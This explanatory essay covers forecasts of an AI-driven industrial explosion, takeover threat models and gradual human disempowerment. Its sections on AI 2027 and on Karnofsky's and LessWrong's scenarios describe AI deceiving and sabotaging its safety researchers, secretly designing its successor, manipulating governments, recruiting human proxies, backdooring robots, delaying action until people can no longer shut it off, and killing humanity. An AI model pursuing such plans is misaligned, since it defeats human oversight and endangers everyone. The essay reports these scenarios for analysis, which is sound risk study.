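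In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), growth economists Chad Jones and Christopher Tonetti expect automation to speed up growth, but so slowly that output is only 4 percent higher in 2040 than it would otherwise have been, and 19 percent higher in 2060. They call the paper very preliminary and single out one problem, their use of ChatGPT to estimate how fast tasks are being automated.

Binder replies that a few tasks machines can't yet do would matter less than people think, because workers freed from all other tasks could do them. If people still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow 20-fold before it ran out of workers, which would take a little over four years at one doubling a year. If people had to do one task in five, growth would stop after a fivefold increase, in less than two and a half years. Binder expects machines to learn the remaining tasks before production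 reaches the limit.

His arithmetic treats workers as interchangeable. In a week, a former accountant could learn to load trucks but not to align the optics in a chip factory. If only 10,000 people had the skill a task needed, freeing a hundred million others would help only as fast as they could learn it. Timothy B. Lee argues that the remaining jobs would also be scattered across many sites.

*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) works out when people would stay essential. Its title refers to the observation that machines find abstract reasoning easier than physical skills that come naturally to people. If computing power is limited, human labour can persist because some physical tasks take a great deal of it to automate. If computing power grows without limit, human labour can persist only if at least one essential physical task is impossible to automate with any amount of it.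 This condition is hard to meet because people are themselves physical systems that do these tasks. Over a few decades, though, a task that needs a great deal of computing power to automate could have much the same effect as an impossible one.

People might also remain necessary as inspectors. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the real limit on growth will be the cost of having humans verify AI's work. Machines can check whether a gear fits, but it is harder to let them decide whether a new chemical plant is safe. A company that skipped human checks would grow faster until a problem it had missed caused a failure.

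It also reports the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.66 percent over ten years, and probably by less than 0.53 percent, because AI struggles to learn tasks that depend on context and have no clear measure of success. Binder objects that a widely cited forecast of this kind holds AI's abilities at roughly their 2023 level for a decade. That objection is fair for AI in general, but it doesn't show that robots will soon master the work.

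The two sides are largely answering different questions. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces the disagreement mainly to how seriously each side takes weak links. Jones and Tonetti estimate what happens while machines gradually take over tasks, and Binder calculates what happens after they have taken over the tasks that industry needs. Binder also counts only physical output, whereas GDP includes services such as haircuts and childcare, which people may always want from other people. Steel production could double every year while the supply of haircuts barely grew.

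Some economic models that do assume full automation fall between the two. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) cites one by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which growth settles at 18 percent a year. The economy would then double in about four years, a slower pace than Binder estimates but far faster than any large economy has sustained.

### Energy and ore

Oil would run short early. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that building enough capital for an economy four times today's size would use up most of the remaining oil. Gas and coal would last longer, but burning them on that scale would do enormous damage to the climate.

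An economy that ran on electricity instead would grow more slowly. With plants running day and night, Binder's baseline economy doubles in about 10½ months. At projected 2030 costs, the doubling time rises to about 17 months with nuclear power and 18 with solar panels and four hours of battery storage. A reader objected that four hours of storage is not nearly enough for a reliable supply, and Binder agreed. More batteries would slow growth further.

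The reason is that power stations take a long time to produce as much as went into building them. The fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* compares how long each sector needs to reproduce its own capital, counting everything its suppliers use. Machine-tool makers need about a month, while solar power generation in an all-electric economy needs about 19 months. An economy with superb robots and ordinary solar panels would therefore grow roughly as fast as solar power could reproduce its own capital. Binder thinks much lighter, short-lived panels could eventually generate the energy used to make them within days, though the design relies on some technology not yet used on a large scale.

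Metals matter less to the calculation. Copper is the most worrying widely used metal, because miners have already taken much of the best ore. In an economy twice today's size, mining a ton of copper would take about 1.4 times as much capital as now, and at ten times the size it would take 3.3 times as much. But mining is a small part of the economy, and aluminium can replace copper in most wiring. Binder estimates that poorer ores would lower the growth rate only from 0.79 to about 0.77 a year over the first several doublings. The planet's ultimate limits are a separate problem that becomes more serious as the number of machines approaches a trillion.

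### Construction delays and hidden shortages

Most factories take one to two years to build, but builders spend the money gradually, so the average dollar is tied up for only about half that time before the factory opens. Binder's technical version tests average delays of up to two years for buildings, which would mean four years of construction. Even then, the economy doubles in about 17 months if plants run day and night. Slow construction would therefore slow an industrial explosion, but the economy would still grow much faster than normal.

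A shortage of one critical product could do more harm. One reader of the series thought advanced computer chips could plausibly become the main bottleneck, because chip-making is very complex and has long lead times. The reader still expected a fairly fast industrial explosion. Binder replied that chips account for only a small share of the capital an automated economy needs, but conceded that he hadn't looked into it in detail and that the shortage might be hidden inside a larger sector of his tables.

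That weakness affects the whole method. Even a table of 402 industries can't show the shortage of precision reducers, the gears that currently limit humanoid production. The method also treats a dollar spent expanding an industry as equally useful whether the industry has a thousand suppliers or one. A large enough economy could work around most such shortages, but each workaround would take time, and a one-year doubling leaves little time for them.

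### Regulation and demand

*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) reviews the main arguments on both sides and lists regulation as one thing that could prevent very fast growth. Governments could limit what AI companies train or where robots may work, as California has done with driverless cars on freeways.

Binder accepts that regulation would slow the process but doubts that it could be stopped, because "someone would say yes". If one US state banned the robots, factories would open in the next, and if one country held back, a rival would soon have a much larger industrial base. With a one-year doubling time, a two-year head start means four times the output.

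His argument is strongest if many countries can build an automated economy on their own. If only a few companies have the necessary AI and only a few suppliers can make the chips, a small group of governments could hold everyone else back for as long as they agreed. Even temporary regulation can matter, because a ten-year delay would give people time to decide what they wanted the machines to do.

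Another reader of Binder's series asked who would buy all this output, since nobody needs a new car every other day. Demand wouldn't be a problem at first. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. But growing tenfold takes only a little over three doublings. After that, most growth would need another purpose, such as an arms race, which another commenter suggested has no natural limit. Without such a purpose, the economy might stop doubling because its owners had enough.

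### Would AGI bring capable robots?

All of these growth rates depend on machines that can do physical work as well as people. Binder argues that AGI would provide them. An AI that could do every remote job would be good at spatial reasoning, physical prediction and real-time control, because jobs such as engineering and animation require these skills. He thinks the machinery has been good enough for decades. Operators have handled radioactive material with remote-controlled arms since the late 1940s, and amputees farm and weld with a split hook, a pair of rigid fingers worked by a cable, with no sense of touch.

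Davidson and Hadshar are more cautious. They expect machines to learn physical work after cognitive work, partly because there is far less recorded data about physical work. Remote-controlled arms are also weaker evidence than Binder suggests. They show that people can do some skilled work through a machine, but not that they can do all of it or do it quickly. In underwater construction and nuclear cleanup, a slow machine is acceptable because the alternative is sending a person into danger.

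Binder has a better answer to the problem of hands, which is that factories need nimble fingers partly because engineers designed the work for people. A robot arm doesn't have to pick up a drill if the drill is bolted to it. If people or AIs redesigned the factories first, robots wouldn't need to match human hands at everything before they could build more robots. Redesign would help much more in a new plant than in an old mine or a repair shop, where robots have to deal with whatever is already there.

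Grilo (2026) comments in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little evidence of how likely it is. Binder's work also can't establish when one would begin. Starting from 10 million capable robots, reaching a billion would take about 7 years if their number doubled every year and about 20 years if it doubled every three years. That 13-year difference is much smaller than the roughly 40-year gap between Ajeya Cotra's and Lee's estimates of when AI could do without people.

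## A robot economy run by a misaligned superintelligence: AI 2027

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* dates the industrial explosion to 2028 and puts a misaligned superintelligence in charge of it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published the scenario in April 2025. It has two endings, "race" and "slowdown". In the race ending, machines kill almost everyone in 2030. Kokotajlo and his co-authors wrote that ending first because it seemed the most plausible to them.

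Most of the story before 2028 is about software. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, automates its own AI research, so each model helps build a better one. One model, Agent-4, is trained mainly to produce research results and ends up valuing knowledge, resources and influence more than its makers' rules. It secretly designs its successor, Agent-5, to make the world safe for Agent-4. By mid-2028 Agent-5 is superintelligent, and the authorities almost always accept its recommendations.

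### From car plants to robot zones

Agent-5 gets its factories through an arms race. It persuades the American military that China is building terrifying new weapons, and the Chinese AIs tell their government the same thing about America. Both governments set up special economic zones, where they waive most regulations and let AI plan production. Investors put in trillions of dollars.

People do the first building. Workers who have lost their jobs to AI move to the zones for very high pay and a share of the profits. Agent-5 directs them through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses, down to the details of factory construction, because its designs are generations ahead of anything they know. The expansion then goes in steps:

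1. Existing factories switch to making robots.
2. The robots help to build new factories and laboratories, which make better robots.
3. The cycle repeats until the robot economy is as large as the human one.
4. By then it has built its own mining machines and solar panels, because human suppliers can no longer meet its needs.

Some of the output goes to weapons and consumer goods, but most goes into more manufacturing capacity. By the end of 2028 the zones make a million robots a month.

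In its slowdown ending, AI 2027 explains where such a number might come from. The United States builds about a million cars a month, so converting a tenth of its car factories might yield 100,000 robots a month. That assumes a converted factory builds one robot for each car it used to build, which fits Denain and Rivière's estimates of output per square foot. At that rate, a million robots a month would need as much factory space as the whole American car industry.

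In their notes to the scenario, Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that a million superintelligences could convert factories about five times as fast as countries did in the Second World War. They heavily discount Jensen Huang's remark that Elon Musk built one of the world's largest data centres in about a tenth of the usual time, and say they would otherwise have projected much faster growth.

### How fast the zones grow

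The zones would double in about a year if they had to supply themselves. They grow faster at first because they can buy materials and old equipment from the human economy. AI Futures Project compares this with several other rates:

| Reference point | Time to double, or to produce its own weight |
|---|---|
| The human economy | About 20 years |
| Countries that developed especially fast | Sometimes under 10 years |
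| A car factory | Under a year |
| Plants and insects | Sometimes weeks |
| Bacteria | Hours |

The car factory figure is based on the Empire State Building, which weighs 365,000 tons and has 2.77 million square feet of floor. Tesla's Shanghai factory has 4.5 million square feet. At the same weight per square foot, it would weigh about 590,000 tons. It makes 750,000 cars a year at about two tons each, or 1.5 million tons, so it produces its own weight in cars in roughly five months.

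But a car factory can't make another car factory. It also buys steel, glass and parts from suppliers, and the comparison leaves out the weight of their plants and mines. Binder's one-year estimate does include the suppliers, but only for an economy that already has the right mix of industries, so the zones would grow more slowly at first.

Kokotajlo and Lifland write that economic growth in the story speeds up by about 1.5 orders of magnitude, or roughly 32-fold. That would cut a 20-year doubling time to about seven and a half months. If robot output started at a million a month and doubled at that pace, the zones would have built about 50 million robots by mid-2030, compared with about 35 million if output doubled every year.

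Either total seems small for a robot economy that has supposedly filled its zones and large parts of the ocean by then, though much of that space could hold solar panels and factories instead of robots. To build a billion robots by mid-2030, the zones would have to double their output about every two months. At the scenario's own growth rates, the takeover comes well before there are billions of robots.

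### The deal and the takeover

By 2029 the United States and China have swarms of drones and new missiles. Their AIs have different goals, but neither wants to fight the other. They propose a treaty under which both countries will replace them with a joint successor, Consensus-1, running on specially designed chips. Consensus-1 serves a compromise between the two misaligned AIs, although it is supposed to want both nations to flourish. Once it replaces them, no rival AI remains. International monitors can confirm that each country has installed the chips, but they cannot learn the new AI's goals from that.

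By late 2029 the zones are overcrowded, and governments open more of them around the world. Most people live on a generous basic income or go through the motions of their old jobs. In 2030 Consensus-1 gets permission to build in areas where people live. It builds around people for about three months, then kills them with biological weapons once it no longer needs them.

The AI waits this long because acting early would be risky. In December 2027 Agent-5 could plausibly stage a coup, but it isn't yet self-sufficient, and people have nuclear weapons and could still switch it off. By contrast, a delay of a few years would forfeit only a tiny fraction of the resources it could eventually reach in space.

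In Filan's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, Eli Lifland puts the point of no return at around the end of 2027, more than two years before the killing. He says the AI wants to be extremely sure that it can survive alone, but admits that he and his co-authors didn't think much about the exact timing. He concedes that it may be odd for the AI to be very confident that people won't take back control, yet unsure that its own industry could survive without them.

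An AI that no longer needed people might still leave them alive. Lifland puts the chance that a misaligned AI would kill everyone below 50 percent, although many of the authors put it close to 50 percent when they wrote the scenario. Keeping people alive, perhaps by moving them all to Antarctica, would slow the AI's industry only a little, so even very slight concern for them might be enough for it to spare them.

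### Why people keep agreeing

The AIs hardly ever have to break the rules, because people approve each step for reasons that make sense at the time:

| Decision | Why it looks reasonable | What the AI gains |
|---|---|---|
| Keep using Agent-4, by a vote of 6–4 | The evidence against it is circumstantial, and China is two months behind | It designs its own successor |
| Reject China's offer of a pause | America is winning | More time to gain influence |
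| Create the zones | The other country seems to be arming | Factories, workers and money |
| Install Consensus-1 | It ends the arms race | No rival AI |
| Let the zones spread | Investors have become trillionaires, and nothing has gone wrong | Land, and independence from people |

The vote on Agent-4 is the last of these decisions for which people have strong warnings of their own. OpenBrain's safety researchers have found signs that Agent-4 is sabotaging their work, and someone has leaked their memo to the *New York Times*. Later, the officials' best adviser is the system they should be checking, which also designed much of the monitoring. Each week without an incident makes it look more trustworthy, although a patient misaligned AI would behave just as well.

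Rejecting the pause is harder to defend. China's leader is frightened by evidence that the AIs are misaligned and offers unprecedented concessions, and most of the American public wants to negotiate. The officials could negotiate a pause, but they refuse because they think they are ahead.

The 2029 deal depends on there being only two AIs that matter. Lifland told Filan that he and his coauthors now think a close race between several American companies is more likely than one clear leader. He thinks the companies' AIs could probably cooperate if all of them were misaligned, but he isn't sure. If some were aligned, the aligned ones might be able to expose the others.

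### A million robots a month

Humanoid makers shipped a little over 16,000 machines in the third quarter of 2026, or about 5,400 a month. To reach a million a month by December 2028, they would have to double their output every three to four months, but it has been doubling about every six months. If output reached 200,000 a year by the end of 2027, as Denain and Rivière project, it would have to grow 60-fold in the following year to reach that rate. None of their wartime cases grew even fivefold a year.

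The scenario's robot count, however, includes autonomous vehicles and specialised assembly-line equipment as well as humanoids. Kokotajlo and Lifland note that many of these robots don't move around and would be better described as machine tools. Factories already make nearly 50,000 robot arms a month, so if those count, output would have to grow about 20-fold to reach a million a month. With drones included, the world passed that rate before the story's robot build-up begins. The monthly total is not very informative unless the robots can do the work of the people they replace.

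The zones also start with car factories, which no humanoid maker has available today. A shortage of parts could still slow production. If all the robots were humanoids of current design, they would need about 24 times as many precision reducers as the world now makes. Denain and Rivière think such an increase is possible by 2030 after a surge in demand, but the scenario allows less than a year. A superintelligence might design joints that need fewer gears, but somebody would still have to build the machines to make them.

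In Binder's model of a planned transition, the number of robots passes 20 million around the fourth year, while in *AI 2027* it would do so after about two years. Part of the difference may be because Binder models only the United States, while the scenario has zones in both America and China. Even with a superintelligence in charge, the scenario's schedule still looks too fast by a year or more.

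In AI 2027, people have already lost control by the time the first zone opens, so slower factories would give them a few more years but wouldn't save them. The delay would matter if control were still in doubt, because the AI would spend those years depending on workers who might turn against it.

### Does a takeover need robots?

The LessWrong post *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* argues that an AI would need robots to keep its power and computers running after killing everyone. An AI that killed everyone today would soon lose its electricity and stop. Without robots, an AI could still destroy humanity and itself, or rule over living people.

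Nanotechnology would be the quickest way to get such machines, since tiny self-copying robots could multiply unnoticed within weeks. Many people doubt this is possible, so the post also describes a slower route. An AI secretly takes over one country through human puppets, has robots build more robots for about a year, and then attacks. The AI is most vulnerable during that year, because other countries might notice and bomb the factories. Chip plants would be the hardest part to replace.

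*One Does Not Simply Replace the Humans* similarly argues that the AI would have to control every stage of the supply chain, from mining silicon to final assembly, and that until it did, it would probably do better to keep people around. AI Impacts adds that this reasoning applies only to an AI with long-term goals. One that didn't care about its own survival could kill people even if it had no robots, just as some murderers also kill themselves.

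Some replies to the LessWrong post questioned how many robots an AI would need. One commenter thought a single robot with a roomful of equipment and some solar panels could salvage enough from the ruins to rebuild industry. Another replied that each robot made from scrap would be less reliable than the last, and that the first would wear out long before it could make a new chip. Existing solar panels last 25 to 30 years, so chips would probably run short before electricity did. A thousand robots would have a better chance than one, but an AI that could wait would have little reason to risk relying on either.

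Others doubted that the AI would have to hide. If it could offer companies data centres maintained by robots, they would happily buy them and help with any work the AI couldn't yet do. The robot sector would then outgrow the human one and take land and resources from people, much as landlords did when they enclosed common land in early modern England. In *AI 2027*, which takes this view, the robot factories are in plain sight, and nobody bombs them because governments asked for them.

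Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, argues in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that AI could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone, even if it started without bodies and wasn't superintelligent. He assumes that training the first human-level AI takes 10³⁰ computing operations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ a second. The computers that trained it could then provide 10¹⁶ seconds of work, enough to run about 300 million copies for a year.

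These copies could earn money online and recruit human allies by persuasion, threats or promises. The allies would rent servers and buy property for an "AI headquarters", which would attract little suspicion because people would officially own it. There the AIs could develop weapons and build robots. They could also help people manufacture robots with hidden backdoors. Karnofsky compares the danger to a huge population of skilled people on another planet who want to bring down civilisation and can reach Earth only through the internet.

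He assumes that the AIs want to overthrow humanity and can coordinate, two of the most disputed points. His numbers also matter less if each copy is smarter. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain first deploys only 400,000 copies of Agent-5, and they are enough to capture a government.

Karnofsky's argument is compatible with the LessWrong post, because he explains how AIs could win and the post is about how they could survive without people. In *AI 2027*, the AI gains control in late 2027 with no robots of its own, but can't safely kill people until 2030. Holding back robots might not prevent a takeover, but it would give the AI a strong reason to keep people alive. People might still have little freedom, since the AI would need them mainly as workers.

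### The slowdown ending

In the other ending, the same committee votes 6–4 to slow down. Researchers find proof that Agent-4 has been deceiving them. They shut it down and replace it with models that reason in readable English, so people can catch them plotting. Better training then produces AIs that really follow their instructions, and by April 2028 one of them, Safer-4, is superintelligent.

The slowdown in this ending applies only to AI research and lasts only a few months, so it doesn't delay the robots. OpenBrain, now worth $10 trillion, starts buying car factories in February 2028. AIs watch the factory workers through cameras and tell them how to install each piece of equipment. OpenBrain's planners project a million robots a month by the middle of the year, about six months earlier than in the race ending. The new robots match or exceed human dexterity in most kinds of movement,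 and the Pentagon gets them first.

Control of the robots depends on who controls the AI. An Oversight Committee of 10 to 20 technology executives and government officials, including the president, must approve any change to the AI's instructions. Members can read one another's conversations with the AI, which makes it harder to plot against the rest. But nobody elected the committee as a whole, and it commands an AI that could run an army of robots. Scott Alexander, a co-author, calls this arrangement "technofeudalism" in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*.

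The committee allows a mostly fair election in 2028, and the scenario leaves open whether the committee later gives up its power. China's AI, which is still misaligned in this ending, secretly betrays its government in return for a share of the resources in space. Around 2030, the AIs of both countries help organise a coup in China that uses drones. People there get elections but no more say over the machines than they had before.

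The AI Futures Project doesn't recommend this course and considers the technical assumptions behind it optimistic. Lifland told Filan that the team had tried to write a safer version with a longer pause, but couldn't make the international politics realistic.

### The authors' current dates

When AI 2027 was published, its authors considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI, but Kokotajlo's median had already moved to 2028, and the others' medians ranged from later in the 2020s to the early 2030s. Alexander suggested reading the story as an 80th-percentile fast scenario.

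Their forecasts have since moved later and then earlier again. In November 2026 Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, gave these estimates, assuming that nobody deliberately slows AI development:

- **Superhuman AI researcher:** likely to arrive in 2027. At this point, a company would rather fire all its human researchers than give up its AI ones.
- **AI that can automate all white-collar work:** a 35 to 65 percent chance before 2028, depending on the author.

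Three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given the superhuman researcher a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029. The change was mainly due to METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI. Lifland and colleagues calculate that this speed-up is five months ahead of the scenario, although *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo 2026) had found that progress on the scenario's measurable predictions was behind schedule.

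Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI closely, thinks some people are overreacting. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent.

Both milestones concern work done on computers. The scenario assumes that by 2027 companies such as Tesla will have produced large fleets of robots and factories to make more, but humanoid makers are well short of that. An AI that could do all white-collar work by the end of 2027 would start with far fewer machines than Agent-5 has in the scenario. On Binder's timetable, it would probably still need human workers in the early 2030s.

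## Losing control through trade and arms races

In *AI 2027*, a superintelligence wants people out of its way. Other writers describe futures in which people lose control without any AI plotting against them. Companies and armies automate to keep up with their rivals, until neither needs people much.

### Extinction as a side effect

Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, sort the ways AI could lead to the deaths of nearly everyone by who, if anyone, intends to kill. Andrew Critch is an AI researcher and Jacob Tsimerman is a mathematician. They wrote the stories for people who hear that AI could cause human extinction and ask how, and they present them as possibilities that people can still avoid. In "unintentional omnicide", nobody wants anyone dead:

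1. **2026:** Companies in many industries hand their correspondence to language models. Customers who reach a human ask for a machine instead.
2. **From 2027:** Humanoids become common. Middle-class professionals increasingly need one to help with their work, and robots make up perhaps 2 percent of the human-shaped figures in big cities.
3. **2028–2029:** Many people think of their robots as friends, and campaigners call the robots' treatment slavery. More and more legislatures eventually give certain robots the same rights as people, and some countries let AI systems hold office.
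4. **2030:** Robots join the workforce as legal persons with their own earnings. They soon do almost all the work, buy most of what companies sell and outnumber human voters.
5. **Later:** Covering farmland with solar panels for machines pays better than growing crops. Pollution that doesn't affect machines gets worse. Most people starve within a few years of the end of farming.

Critch and Tsimerman don't say when people could still stop this. The last easy opportunity seems to come between 2028 and 2030, before robots can own property and vote. Until robots have those rights, their earnings belong to people or companies, and an ordinary law could protect farmland. Afterwards, passing the same law would require robots' votes. If every copy of a model had a vote, a company could also easily produce enough robots to win an election.

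The story's dates are much too early for robots to have replaced most workers. Even 10 million humanoids a year, the top of Denain and Rivière's plausible range for 2030, couldn't replace most of the world's 3.5 billion workers that year. Critch and Tsimerman also don't explain why, when the robots pledge to donate their earnings to charity, none of that charity feeds the starving.

### The production web

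In Critch's earlier story of a "production web", from *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), people also lose control, even though only they have political rights, including the vote.

The scenario begins with software that helps managers run their companies. It turns out to be able to do most of their work, and companies that don't use it fall behind. The most automated companies negotiate fastest, so they increasingly trade with one another. Construction firms, utilities, suppliers of materials and robot-run factories eventually form a network that needs nothing from outside. These companies stop using banks, which are too slow, and regulators lose the paper trail.

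Boards of directors can no longer tell whether their companies are serving people or just keeping them content. The courts don't help, because they judge competition cases by whether consumers are worse off, and goods have never been cheaper. By the time people are sure that something is wrong, they depend on the companies for basic needs. The companies go on using up farmland, drinking water and oxygen until people can't survive.

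In other versions of Critch's story, engineers lose their jobs before managers do, or banks automate instead of dropping out, but the ending is the same. He compares the process to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the rest keep going and that person catches up. Similarly, making one company's AI safer might achieve little, because a less careful competitor would take its customers. Critch therefore wants people to reduce the competitive pressure as well as improve individual systems.

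The opportunity to stop the production web closes earlier than in the 2025 story. In the version with automated banks, governments demand detailed reports from the companies, but some countries relax their rules to attract business and the others have to follow. Once people can no longer live without the companies' goods, a government could shut the web down only by fighting a civil war against the companies and everyone who relies on them.

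Critch argues that competing companies' goals would drift from their owners' wishes without any AI intending it. Boards would tell their automated chief executives to consult them less often, because meetings slow the company down. Every board might wish the others would slow down too, without managing to arrange it. This is his reply to the objection that a company that really served its shareholders could compete just as hard and still pay them dividends.

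How quickly a company or country would fall behind its competitors by looking after people depends on how much it spends on them. Suppose two economies would each double every year if they reinvested everything. If one does so and the other spends 1 percent of its output on people, the second would be only about 7 percent smaller after ten years. If it spent 20 percent, it would be a quarter of its rival's size.

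Americans now consume about four-fifths of their output, but if output grew a hundredfold, maintaining today's living standards would take less than 1 percent of it. So the pressure to abandon people would be strongest when robots had just begun to replace them, and would weaken if people kept their share for long enough.

### Why governments and employers need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the most developed argument of this kind. It argues that economies and governments serve people partly because they need human labour, and partly because people vote and choose what to buy. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70 percent of GDP and pay for work is about 60 percent. If machines did the work, most people would lose their wages and, with them, most of their influence over what companies make.

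Software alone could remove only some of this dependence. A government with excellent AI but no robots would still need people to drive trucks, repair power lines and guard buildings. Robots could take over the physical part:

| What a state or company needs | What people gain from that need | What AI software could replace | What robots could replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour | Wages, and the power to strike | Office work | Farming, building, transport and repairs |
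| Taxes | Schools, and a say in how the state spends money | Income tax on office workers | Income tax on manual workers |
| Soldiers and police | Forces that may refuse to act against the public | Analysts and planners | Guards, patrols and combat troops |

Kulveit and colleagues support the argument with historical examples. States that needed educated workers and motivated armies had reason to build schools and extend political rights. In South Korea and Taiwan, investment in education under autocratic governments helped lead to democracy after two generations. By contrast, "rentier states", which rely on income from oil or similar sources, depend less on their citizens and tend to listen to them less.

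That evidence is suggestive, but oil doesn't always have this effect. Norway was already a stable democracy when it struck oil in 1969, and it has remained one. A country with strong institutions may be able to keep them when its income starts coming from machines. But Norway still needs its people to work, and no state has ever been able to do without the labour of nearly all its people.

Carvalho (2025), an economist, reaches a similar conclusion in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*. He argues that industrial countries built welfare states to prevent revolution. If robots made workers unnecessary and armies no longer depended on the size of the population, the rich would have little reason to pay for public education or a basic income. Carvalho calls this a tail risk, an unlikely but extreme outcome, and recommends strong competition policy to stop a few AI companies from controlling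 most of the economy.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In the milder one, people may be richer than ever but have little say over the economy. In the more severe one, machines outbid people for land, energy and materials until many can't afford necessities. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) presents the severe version as a flow chart that runs from widespread use of AI, through job losses, to people being unable to meet their basic needs. No single AI causes the harm, so much of the protection would have to come from managing how society adopts AI and making sure people's needs are met.

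*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises this scenario and a similar one for gaps in their mechanisms, and notes that such accounts assume uninterrupted progress in AI. The move from mild to severe disempowerment is probably the weakest step. People's loss of influence explains why a government might neglect them, but not why it would let them starve when feeding them cost almost nothing.

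### Obedient AI and powerless people

In Rudolf Laine's scenario *A History of the Future, 2025–2040*, AI does what its owners tell it to do, and most people still lose their leverage. Researchers learn to control AI systems' goals in time. By around 2030 most office workers only supervise AI, and companies have stopped hiring. Robots can do nearly all manual work by 2034. Laine then measures the robot workforce by the number of human workers it could replace:

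| Year | Robot labour, in human workers |
|---|---|
| 2035 | 1 billion |
| 2036 | 3 billion |
| 2037 | 15 billion |
| 2038 | 90 billion |
| 2039 | 600 billion |
| 2040 | 4.5 trillion |

Laine has the total doubling every four to five months for four years from 2036. That rate is at the fast end of Binder's estimate for an economy that has redesigned its production methods. The number of machines could be much lower than the table suggests, since one robot can do the work of several people.

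Governments respond in different ways:

- **United States:** A law of 2033 bars robot makers from selling most services directly to consumers. Ordinary people can borrow money to buy, say, ten plumbing robots and apply for a local licence to hire them out. But one robot plumber is much like another, so success depends on connections, and a few families end up with most of the licences.
- **China:** The Communist Party promises to maintain a population of at least a billion Han Chinese at a comfortable standard of living, under permanent Party control.
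- **India, Bangladesh and Brazil:** They ban robots and AI and cut off almost all foreign trade.
- **Some dictatorships:** Rulers who no longer need workers or fear revolt neglect or abuse their people. North Korea lets much of its population starve.

Laine calls the underlying problem the "intelligence curse", by analogy with the resource curse of oil states. In the scenario, Americans and Chinese people depend for protection mainly on their leaders' view of themselves as lovers of freedom or guardians of a civilisation. Spending on people becomes like today's foreign aid, which few politicians oppose in principle but which is always easy to cut.

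Even so, people could be very well off. Laine expects governments to struggle to spend more than 1 percent of their resources on people. But manufacturing output in the scenario is more than a thousand times higher in 2040 than in 2025, so 1 percent of it would be more than ten times all of 2025's output. Most of the rest goes to competition between states and among the rich, and a growing share goes to projects that no human understands. The owners could in theory stop this, but they see their wealth rising and have no reason to.

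### Drones and robots in Ukraine

War puts more pressure on people to automate than trade does, and this is already happening in Ukraine. The defence ministry recorded more than 819,000 drone strikes on video in 2025 and credited drones with over 80 percent of the enemy targets destroyed, according to Gamereactor's *Ukraine says drones now destroy over 80% of enemy targets*. *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (Thomas, 2026) reports that by September 2026, former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov was putting drones' share of battlefield strikes at 95 percent and calling for an "Army of Robots". Counts based on video may favour drones because, unlike artillery shells, they film their own strikes.

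Ukraine is automating partly because it is short of soldiers. *‘We don’t have infantry’* (Livingstone, 2026) describes a front line that machines increasingly hold. Money.bg's *Украйна гради военна индустрия за близо $7 милиарда около бойните роботи* reports that production of ground robots rose by 488 percent in 2025, and that the robots carried out more than 7,000 missions in January 2026, mostly delivering ammunition and evacuating the wounded. An American company sent two humanoid robots to the front for reconnaissance, apparently the first use of humanoids in a war zone.

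In April, President Zelenskyy announced that drones and ground robots had captured a Russian position without infantry. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* reports more than 22,000 ground-robot missions in the first three months of the year. That implies about 7,500 a month in February and March, only slightly more than in January.

Most of these machines still have human operators. The Decoder cites a report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, which found no weapons in Ukraine that chose and attacked targets entirely by themselves. But armies want more autonomy because it makes drones more effective. According to the report, hit rates rise from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent when software guides a small drone over the last stretch, partly because the drone no longer needs a radio link that the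 enemy can jam. An army that insisted on human control to the end would need roughly four to eight times as many drones to hit the same number of targets.

In 2024, only about one in 200 Ukrainian drones had such AI. By May 2026, Ukraine was using longer-range drones that could find and track targets themselves after people had chosen an area and sent them towards it (Teslova, 2026, *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines*).

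The war shows that an army under enough pressure will hand over tasks as soon as machines can do them. But soldiers are still necessary, especially to hold ground, as the analysts cited by Gamereactor point out.

### Wars that nobody chooses

In another of Critch and Tsimerman's stories, robots make countries more self-sufficient, so they trade less and have less to lose from war. Each country guards its borders with millions of drones, and its leaders program them to attack under set conditions, partly to look tough in negotiations. A small violation sets off an automatic response, which then meets the conditions for a larger one. Leaders who try to reverse the process look weak to their own voters.

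Keeping a person in charge might not prevent this. Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* describes a "flash war" in which a faulty warning system triggers all-out retaliation. The response is automatic in one version, while in another people make the decision, but they have orders to retaliate and no information except the faulty system's warning, so they retaliate too.

Human judgement has made a difference before. In 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly decided that a satellite warning of American missiles was false. But Petrov had several minutes to think and was willing to doubt the machine. An officer supervising thousands of drones might not have that much time, and might not be willing to doubt software that had always been right.

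### Who can command the robots?

Civilian robots could also become a military danger. In *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) at the research organisation RAND consider what might happen if an enemy or a misaligned AGI took control of the cars, drones and household robots already inside a country. They warn that millions of robots could be "a software update away" from serving an adversary. The worst case would involve machines that can move freely, have skilled hands and carry enough computing power to run an AGI.

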